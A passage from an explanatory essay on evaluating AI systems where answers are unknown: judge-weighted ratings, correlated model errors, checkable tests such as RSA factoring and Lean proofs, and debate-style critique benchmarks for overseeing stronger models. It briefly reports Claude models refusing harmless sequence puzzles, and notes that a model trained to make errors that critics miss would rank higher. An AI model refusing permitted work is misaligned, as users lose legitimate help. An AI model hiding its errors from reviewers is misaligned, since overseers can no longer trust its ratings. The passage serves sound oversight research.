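A small case shows why this can work. Suppose A, B and C answer two-way questions and their errors are independent. Let c be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two judges,

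2 × agreement − 1 = c of the first × c of the second

If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c² for A is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. When B and C both disagree with A, their answer is only slightly more likely to be right than A's, with odds of about 9.3 to 9.

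Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the analyst has to assume that most judges do better than chance. The assumption of independent errors matters even more. If C copied B, the two would agree on every question, and each would agree with A on 74%. The calculation would then rate B and C as 100% accurate and A, who is actually the best judge, as only 74% accurate.

### Ratings with a weight for each voter

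Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimated voters and AI models together in this spirit. They replaced the constant in the chess formula with a number θ for each voter:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A voter with a large θ nearly always picks the higher-rated model, a voter with θ = 0 guesses at random, and a voter with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-rated model. θ is the discrimination parameter from item response theory, applied to a voter instead of a question.

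The test data were 4,321 votes on 20 models, cast in 2023 by 42 people with at least 50 votes each. The new formula forecast votes only slightly better, with a squared error of 0.1208 instead of 0.1238. It helped more when the researchers scrambled or reversed the votes of fewer than half of the voters. The new rankings then had about 30% as many inconsistencies as ordinary ones, and a negative θ identified the altered voters with about 90% accuracy.

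Reversing the sign of every rating and every θ leaves the forecasts unchanged, so when the researchers put no restriction on θ, five runs from different starting points gave one order twice and its exact reverse three times. They therefore made the θs add up to 1, assuming that most voters are conscientious. They call θ ability, but it measures how well a person's votes fit the overall ranking, so someone who sees a mistake that everybody else misses would get a low θ.

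*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* applies the same formula to AI judges. In its simulations, 95% confidence intervals from the weighted model contained the true ratings about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained them less often as data accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. On early Chatbot Arena data, fitting a weight for each of ten AI judges raised the correlation between their ranking and the ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996, and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

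The researchers fitted weights to a panel of judges they had classified beforehand as six weaker and two better. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, and the two better judges got the highest. But the paper warns against reading a weight as "a measure of objective correctness", because it measures how closely a judge follows the ranking that the panel itself produced.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel for which one weight per judge is not enough. Program A is correct but terse, and program B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two generalists prefer B 85% of the time, so A gets 31% of the pooled votes and ranks below B. The paper's method adds a second term for tastes that the consensus can't explain. It reports both the panel's consensus, with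 B first, and the expert's own ranking, with A first.

On Chatbot Arena data, this method raised the share of unseen votes that the model predicted correctly from 58% to 65%. In a simulation with six judges who knew mathematics and three who knew coding, it recovered the intended ranking in 48 of 50 runs. Using weights alone recovered it in 35 runs, and pooling the votes never did. The method can reveal that judges disagree systematically, but someone still has to know which judges understand code. It also fails when one bias is large enough. Adding a biased source with about as many comparisons as the whole original panel reduced the ranking's correlation with the original ranking to between 0.17 and 0.62 on three datasets and to −0.33 on a fourth.

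### How the worse model can rank first

Copied errors cause a similar problem when an analyst scores models against pooled labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong on a set of questions with two possible answers.

| Model | Really right | How it agrees with the labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, whose errors are independent of the labels' | 97% | both right 92.15%, both wrong 0.15% | 92.3% |
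| Y, which repeats every label error | 93% | both right 93%, both wrong 5% | 98% |

Y ranks first, but it breaks the assumption behind the program's minimum accuracy because it is never right where the label is wrong. If the annotators agreed with one another on 90% of the questions, their average accuracy could be at most 94.9%, and the method would certify Y, but not X, as superhuman.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a whole ranking can reverse in this way. Suppose a judge answers questions with two possible answers and marks other models against its own answers. The judge is right on 80% of the questions, and every model is right wherever the judge is. Any further correct answer then contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake. A model that is right on 85% of the questions contradicts the judge on 5% and scores 95%, while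 a model that is right on 95% contradicts it on 15% and scores 85%.

Real models are less neatly nested, but their order still changed drastically when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge itself got 79% of the questions right. They also showed that a judge whose verdicts are 95% correct can misstate a model's accuracy by five points in either direction. To guarantee the right order for two models that are two points apart, more than 99% of the verdicts on each model would have to be correct.

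### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

How much this matters depends on how often AI models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they had different developers.

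In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. They also found that AI judges, already known to favor their own output, give higher marks to other models that resemble them. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen was right on 41% of multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama on 51%.

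Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If two strong models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the benchmark records the same error for both. If 3% of the keys are wrong, such questions could make up a tenth of the recorded errors of a model marked wrong on 30% of questions, but half those of a model marked wrong on 6%. Recorded errors would look more alike as models improved, even if their real mistakes did not.

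Studies from 2026 suggest that the current leading models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on the same pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, so a weaker judge can add more new evidence to a panel than another strong one. On a second dataset, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others.

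A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas with independent errors all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. That panel still did better than any of its members.

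Average correlations can understate the risk that every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 0.11%.

More capable models don't always share errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' deviations were strongly correlated over 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. An analyst can't infer from ability alone whether errors are independent, and so has to measure the correlation for each panel and kind of task, which requires some known answers.

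### How many true labels a judge can save

An analyst with a few true labels can combine them with many cheap verdicts from an AI judge. The judge marks all the answers, and the analyst uses the answers with true labels to estimate how far its marks are off on average and subtracts that. The result has no systematic error, whatever the judge's biases. Its precision depends on r, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the true labels are worth at most

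1/(1 − r²)

times their number. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers, r² is at most one half. The judge then at best doubles the value of the true labels. If measuring a model to a given precision takes 1,000 true labels without a judge, it takes at least 500 with one.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge's marks are also correct on 950. Even if the judge spots all 50 of the model's mistakes, its 50 errors must be false alarms, so half of the answers it rejects are right. The factor is then 1.9. If the judge spots only 25 of the mistakes, it also raises 25 false alarms, and the factor drops to 1.3. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the judge's errors obscure them more easily.

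In tests on MMLU and on a set of conversations marked by GPT-4, the factor stayed below two, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence raised the factor somewhat, but not above two for models at the judge's own level. The theorem also applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they assess.

The limit disappears where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many errors as the model, the factor can be as high as 20. The theorem also assumes that the analyst randomly selects which questions get true labels, and random selection is often wasteful.

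### What a few verified answers add

To find out whether model X or Y is better, an analyst needs to verify only the questions on which the two disagree, because the others affect both scores equally. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on about 9.6% of two-way questions, and X is right in 71% of those cases. Verifying 31 of these disagreements, picked at random, would put X ahead 99% of the time. A random sample of all the questions would have to be about ten times as large to contain as many disagreements. Checking only disagreements ranks the models but doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

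Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check their assumptions. For Y, the most useful questions to check would be those where it agrees with the pooled label. About 5% of those shared answers are wrong, so checking 100 at random would almost certainly find at least one error that both made. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* likewise uses a few trusted labels to test a proposed correction, separately for each judge, bias and task.

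Analysts can also use verified answers to measure a judge's error rates, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimate of accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 76% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cautions that comparisons between models are more fragile than single estimates, because the judge's error rates may differ from model to model. Suppose a second model writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers and still 90% of its right ones. The judge would then accept 76% of this model's answers if its accuracy were only 72%. An analyst who applied the error rates measured on the first model to both would conclude that they were equally accurate, so each model needs its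 own verified answers.

All these corrections depend on the verified answers being correct. If the experts who supply those answers share the annotators' misconceptions, they will confirm Y's errors instead of exposing them.

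## Test problems the examiner can check but not solve

An examiner can create some problems by starting from the answer, so nobody has to supply a verified one. A pupil can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051 in a minute. Finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone takes longer, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A home computer can multiply two 135-digit primes instantly, but until September 2026 nobody had publicly recovered two such primes from their product. To check a proposed pair of factors, the examiner only has to multiply them and compare the result with the published number, even if the examiner has forgotten the original primes.

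### Factoring as a graded scale

The company RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 as a public challenge, because a widely used form of encryption relies on factoring being hard. From 2020 the record stood at 829 bits (binary digits). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as the 896-bit number does. Multiplying the full factors completes the check.

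The best known method for numbers like these is the number field sieve. The work it takes to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This puts the challenge numbers on a scale without anybody having to judge how well a solver reasons:

| Number | Bits | First factored | Work compared with RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | 0.16 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 2019 | 0.37 |
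| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 |
| A 1024-bit key | 1024 | not yet publicly | 200 |

Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to be about three times as hard to factor, which is close to the formula's 2.6. The formula is less reliable when the numbers differ greatly in size. It gives a 2048-bit key about 90 billion times the difficulty of RSA-260, while Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, gets roughly 10 billion from a different set of equations.

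A higher record doesn't necessarily mean a more able solver. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so around 1,100 graphics processors must have been running at once. By the formula, anyone with 2.6 times as many processors could have factored a number 34 bits longer in the same ten days without any new ideas.

Software matters as much. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, factored RSA-240 and solved a discrete logarithm problem, which is related to factoring, of the same size. The formula predicts that the discrete logarithm should take 2.2 times as much work as the previous record, at 768 bits. On similar hardware, its longest stage took 25% less time, so better methods and settings had made that stage about three times as efficient. The scale can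 shift again at any time. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. To compare two AI systems by the numbers they factor, an examiner would have to give both the same processors, time and starting software.

Multiplying the factors also can't show who deserves credit for finding them. Scientific American's early report on RSA-260 said that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited graphics processors and AI agents. Claude adapted Weis's existing software to run on graphics processors. People have to judge how much of the record counts as Claude's ability.

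### Sequences built from hidden rules

Factoring tests a single skill. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) applies the same approach to finding patterns in general. Its test, C-test ONE, shows a system the beginning of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. The examiner knows the answer because a rule generated the sequence. In one item, the rule takes one term in turn from the three Michelin star levels, the five basic tastes (sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami) and the days of the week, and restarts each list when it runs out. The sequence therefore begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The system sees the first 13 terms, which end where "2 stars" comes up for the second time, and the right answer is umami, friday, 3 stars, sweet, saturday.

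AI models do nearly all the work of making and checking the items, in four steps.

**Writing a rule.** Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast, cheap model, invents a plain-English rule on a given theme, with a requested number of facts to recall and operations to perform. It also writes out the sequence.

The same model then gets only the rule and has to reproduce the sequence consistently over repeated attempts. Of 151 rules, 107 passed.

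**Excluding rival continuations.** Any finite sequence fits many rules. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. To decide when a rival is too contrived to count, the test measures the length of each rule's description in bits. A language model assigns each word a probability based on its context. A word with probability P adds −log₂ P bits, so a word with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits.

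The shortest description of the stars, tastes and days is 131.5 bits long. A rival counts if it is at most 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest "except" clause. After five terms, "repeat these five terms" takes 138.9 bits, so the item isn't yet fair. The test therefore shows more terms, which makes such rivals longer. After 13 terms, the shortest rival takes 165.0 bits, above the limit of 152.1, and the item passes. In all, 71 items passed.

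**Measuring difficulty.** A small model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, sees the opening terms and tries to continue the sequence. If it fails, it gets a hint, and the procedure looks for the cheapest hint that works. The difficulty is

cost of the hint in bits + log₂(number of tokens the model generates)

where tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. With no hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. It cost 31.6 bits and the model needed 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. The measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on search. Somebody who knew nothing and tried hints systematically, the most probable first, would need up to about 2^41.8 steps, and each further bit doubles the search.

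Qwen3-14B could certify 51 items in this way, including many it could not have solved unaided. Checking a supplied rule is much easier than finding it, just as multiplying is easier than factoring. An item's difficulty is also available before any system has solved it, whereas item response theory can't place an item on a difficulty scale until some test-takers solve it.

### How twelve systems did

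Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models, from two small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had three attempts per item, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
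| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, which was about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the ten systems that Epoch AI's index also covers, the ranking by ability and the index's ranking had a correlation of +0.76.

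The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these points the supra-intelligence window, because it leaves room to measure stronger systems. It contains only ten items, however, and none between 303 and 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts, but with so few items its true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret for eight of the ten hardest items. Some Claude models refused to answer, perhaps because the sequences looked like attempts to get around their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo then used versions that pass refused requests to another model, so roughly two fifths of the replies under Fable 5.1's name probably came from that other model.

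The difficulty is only an upper bound, since the search may have missed a hint that takes fewer bits. The six strongest systems solved two of the ten items rated hardest, at 237 and 242 bits, on 78% and 61% of attempts. The hints for these two were long because they spelled out lists such as the colours of the rainbow and the chess pieces. A system that thinks of those lists unprompted doesn't need most of the bits.

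The measure can also fail in the other direction. A rule could take the first digits of a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The rule fits in a sentence, so it scores low on the measure, but a solver can't infer it from the terms. Such items have stayed out of the test only because Qwen3-14B can't compute a hash without tools. With a stronger reference model, they might get in.

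Simpler measures predict success nearly as well as difficulty in bits. The length of the original rule in characters has a correlation of −0.68 with success, so much of the result may just be that longer rules are harder. Among the harder half of the items, difficulty in bits predicted the success of the six strongest systems better than rule length did, with a correlation of −0.48 against −0.31. The results also depend on the examiner's own ability. With a smaller reference model, Qwen3-8B, only 32 items passed, none was harder than 190 bits, and the correlation between difficulty in bits and success was weaker, at −0.53.

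A person still has to check the items. One short sequence passed the filter for rival readings even though its opening also fits a nursery rhyme, a simpler reading than the intended rule, and most systems got it "wrong". The test also contains only sequences, in English and mostly about Western culture, so a system could do very well on it and still be poor at other tasks, such as designing an experiment.

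### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, the examiner doesn't need to know the answers beforehand. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. Like confirming a checkmate, this requires no insight into why the proof works.

Eisele mentions that in November 2026 a research version of Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Its meaning is easiest to see in two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion products, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for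 the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic released a version of the proof for Lean, so people can confirm it without being as good at complexity theory as Claude.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant by the question. Small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An examiner who asks for a proof that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers has set an impossible task, because 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. A wrong definition can also make a problem too easy. VP allows a different sequence of steps for each size of table. If the formal definition required one program to cover every size, it would exclude some possible shortcuts, and the theorem would be weaker than the one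 people wanted. A reader also has to check that the file doesn't add an axiom of its own. These checks take far less work than checking the proof, but they require someone who understands the definitions.

As Hernández-Orallo points out, nobody knows how hard a theorem is to prove until someone has proved it. If one system proves it and another doesn't, the first wins that comparison, but the result doesn't show how much better it is. Once the proof is public, later systems may have had access to it.

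### Questions nobody has answered

Most open questions have no formal version. *UQ* (2025) is a benchmark of such questions. Since there is no answer key, AI validators screen the candidate answers, mainly to rule out false ones rather than to prove any correct. *UQ* warns that the validators are often wrong, but says they can still help the people who review the answers afterwards.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate answers are correct, and a validator passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 18 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so reviewers have to read only 116 answers instead of 1,000. But if a leaderboard counted every passed answer as correct, about five in six of those answers would be wrong, and the leaderboard would favour systems whose mistakes are hard to spot.

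Measuring a validator's error rates requires known answers, so the researchers used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with an answer key, as a stand-in for unsolved questions. That is reasonable, but some expert could already answer each question in it, and a validator might do worse on questions nobody has solved. Human reviewers make the final decision, and they may not recognise a correct answer to a question they couldn't solve. Some questions may also be unanswered only because few people have tried them, so solving one doesn't necessarily show superhuman ability.

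### Forecasts

When a system makes a forecast, nobody knows the outcome, but the examiner can score the forecast once the outcome is known. The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a system gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

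Marking forecasts against events is slow and noisy. Suppose each of a set of independent events has a 70% chance of happening, and forecaster A always says 70% while forecaster B always says 60%. A's average Brier score will tend towards 0.21 and B's towards 0.22 (lower is better), but luck affects the score on a single question by much more than this difference. It takes about 340 questions for A's expected lead to reach two standard errors, and more if many of the questions depend on the same election. The examiner also can't mark a forecast about 2040 until 2040.

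If these events really are that uncertain, nobody could beat 0.21 on them in the long run. For real events, we don't know the best possible score, so we can't tell from a forecaster's score how far they are from it.

People still write the questions and decide the outcomes. A question like "Will there be a ceasefire by June?" needs a rule for whether a truce counts if it covers only part of the front or collapses after six hours. The person applying the rule doesn't need to be good at forecasting.

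### Contradictions as evidence of error

If events haven't yet marked a forecast, an examiner can still ask whether a system's answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this idea in three fields where correct answers are hard to get. In each, they looked for pairs or groups of answers that break a rule people can understand:

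- A chess program gave opposing evaluations to boards that were the same for all practical purposes. For example, when nobody can castle any more, a position and its left-to-right mirror image must be equally good for White.
- GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again. A record for the 100 metres can only fall or stay the same.
- An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

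In the chess example, an examiner who can't tell which side is winning can still be certain that at least one evaluation is wrong. Such contradictions also put a lower limit on the error rate. If a program names opposite winners for 80 of 1,000 mirrored pairs, at least 80 of its 2,000 evaluations (4%) are wrong, and the true rate could be much higher.

The examiner can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer is right. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, in a separate question, a 55% chance of not winning. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, and the error could be in either forecast or both. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. This lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.011 whether the candidate wins or loses, so the original forecasts were worse than they needed to be, but the corrected ones may still be far from the truth.

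The rules can require judgement. The mirror rule follows from the rules of chess, but the bail rule rests on a view of what should count against a defendant. A lawyer might think of a case where the extra conviction changes which procedure applies, and an examiner would have to rule that out before calling the decision a mistake.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself on a question and its opposite, and a chess program that rates every position equal passes the mirror test. A system can also pass by making consistent mistakes, as KataGo probably would have by misjudging a ring of stones the same way on a mirrored board. Ranking systems by their number of contradictions could put a useless one first, so the checks work best alongside some measure of accuracy, even one that covers only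 the easier questions.

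## Rival systems as critics, with a weaker adjudicator

A witness of error is a short piece of evidence against one answer that a judge can check without assessing the rest of that answer. Unlike a contradiction between two answers, it shows which answer is wrong. Suppose a system asserts that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, so a judge who tried a few values would probably believe the claim. A rival system then replies "n = 40". The judge works out that 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and rules against the claim without knowing any number theory.

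The same approach could help the reader who missed a dropped sign in a physics derivation. He can't assess two pages of mathematics, but if a critic tells him that a minus sign disappears between lines 14 and 15, he may be able to check that step by expanding one bracket. The critic still has to understand the derivation well enough to find the error, but it can be a rival AI system that the reader doesn't trust, as long as he checks the bracket himself.

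### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a rating method on this idea. They call an answer critique-resilient if no rival has produced a witness against it that an adjudicator upholds. AI models write the questions, answer them and look for errors, and people rule only on disputed claims:

1. Model A, the author, writes a question and its own answer.
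2. Every other model tries to break both. If the adjudicators uphold a single objection, the question drops out. This stops A from setting problems that it can't solve itself.
3. Model B answers the question or admits failure, which counts as a win for A.
4. A either accepts B's answer, which counts as a win for B, or names an error in it.
5. If A names an error, the two models can argue about it for up to five turns each.
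6. The models not involved vote on A's criticism. If they disagree, a person decides. A wins if the adjudicators uphold the criticism, and B wins if they reject it. If the person can't decide, the result doesn't count.

A critic can claim that an answer contains a specific error, that the question is ambiguous or inconsistent, or that the answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. The last claim stops a model from winning with an impenetrable answer, but it also means a correct answer can lose because it is too terse for the adjudicator to check.

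A ruling can be so narrow that an adjudicator only needs to look up two definitions. One published dispute concerned an infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix and its eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describe it. The answer defined the "trace norm" as the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the first norm is 5 and the second is 7. The answering model conceded the point, and five of the six judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted for the defender even though it described the criticism as valid in its explanation.

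### Two ratings for each model

The chance that B's answer survives is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(β_B − α_A − δ)))

Here β_B is B's strength as an answerer, α_A is A's strength as an author, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's typical question. This is Rasch's formula with an item's difficulty split into α_A and δ. If β_B is 2 and α_A is 1, B's answer survives 73% of the time on a typical question by A and 50% of the time on one with δ = 1. As in other item response models, the results determine α and δ.

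Marro and colleagues use a single rating, α, for both writing hard questions and spotting errors in the answers, because the results don't separate the two skills. Suppose other models get 20% of A's questions wrong and A catches every error, so 80% of the answers survive. If the models got 40% wrong and A caught only half of the errors, 80% would still survive, even though A's questions would be harder and A would be a worse critic. They suggest that cases where two critics disagree about the same answer could partly separate the skills, but they leave this to future work.

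### Eight models and 2,464 answers

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in all, and the other seven models were to answer each question.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of a question and an answering model | 2,464 |
| The question survived the rivals' objections | 1,897 |
| The model gave an answer | 1,819 |
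| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author named an error | 618 |
| The adjudicators upheld the criticism | 593 |

The last number follows from the authors' 671 wins, 78 of which came from models that failed to answer. The four strongest models produced a valid question in all 44 fields, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8, even with five attempts at each.

The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, or roughly half an hour per claim. These included claims from preliminary experiments, and only 44 concerned answers in the main experiment.

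The answerer ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AIME scores fall into two groups. Four models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four between 6% and 20%. Ranking the strong group first and ordering the models randomly within each group would give an average correlation of 0.76 with AIME, which is within the 95% interval around 0.85 (0.74 to 0.95).

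The method can clearly distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but the experiment gives little evidence that it can rank the strong ones. When Marro and colleagues later had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, mark the answers, it judged 97% to 99% of the four strongest models' answers correct. The questions these models set one another therefore produced few errors by which to rank them.

To test whether a weak adjudicator is good enough, the researchers had each of the eight models adjudicate in turn and recalculated the ratings. The new answerer rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 1. With eight models, a correlation of 0.98 means that two adjacent models swapped places. The order stayed the same even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly by GPT-5.4's marking.

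The adjudicators had little influence on the ranking. In 1,279 of the 1,897 results, the author accepted the answer or the other model gave none, so there was nothing to adjudicate. In the remaining 618, the adjudicators nearly always upheld the criticism. Upholding every criticism without reading it would have changed only 25 results, or 1.3% of the total.

The weak adjudicators also had help. Capable critics had usually located the error already, and the adjudicators were instructed to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation. A real test of the adjudicators would need critics that often allege errors that don't exist.

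### Errors that nobody finds

An upheld witness proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer without one may still contain an error that these critics didn't find within the limits set. After the first stage, the question's author is the only critic, so if GPT-5.2 makes a mistake on one of GPT-3.5's questions and GPT-3.5 can't find it, GPT-5.2 wins.

Missed errors do little damage to a ranking if critics miss the same share of every system's errors. Suppose X answers 95% of questions correctly and Y answers 80%:

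| Errors that critics find | X's answers survive | Y's answers survive | X's lead in chess points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 80% | 271 |
| Half of each system's | 97.5% | 90% | 255 |
| All of X's, a tenth of Y's | 95% | 98% | −165 |

In the last row, Y ranks first although it makes four times as many errors. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by training it to make fewer errors or to make errors that are harder to find.

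Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4's judgments as ground truth for checking the critics. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's criticisms, including 95% of GPT-3.5's. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But they also give each critic an F1 score, which combines the share of alleged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the critic found. These scores are almost exactly what they would be if no critic had missed anything, so the check apparently covered only the errors that critics alleged, which would let a critic score very well by objecting only to obvious errors.

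They also looked for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 found one in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 18% for GPT-3.5 paired with GPT-4o and at most 0.4% for any two of the four strongest models. This is encouraging, but strong models tend to make the same errors, and two answers with the same error don't contradict each other. GPT-5.4 may share some of those errors.

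Other evidence suggests that finding a witness can be hard. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) asked language models for inputs on which incorrect programs from a coding competition would fail. The models often couldn't find the flaw, even with a correct program for comparison. Today's critics are better, but they also have to find errors in the work of better systems.

Researchers can at least repeat the test later with a stronger critic if they keep the old questions and answers. An answer that survived criticism in 2026 can still lose in 2027, so a rating of this kind should come with a date and a list of the critics.

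### How a limited judge can settle a dispute

The method borrows from debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

There is mathematical support for the idea. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. In the simplest case, one debater, Alice, carries out a long calculation and writes down the result of every step. Each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. Her opponent, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, that is

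log₂(s) + 3 bits

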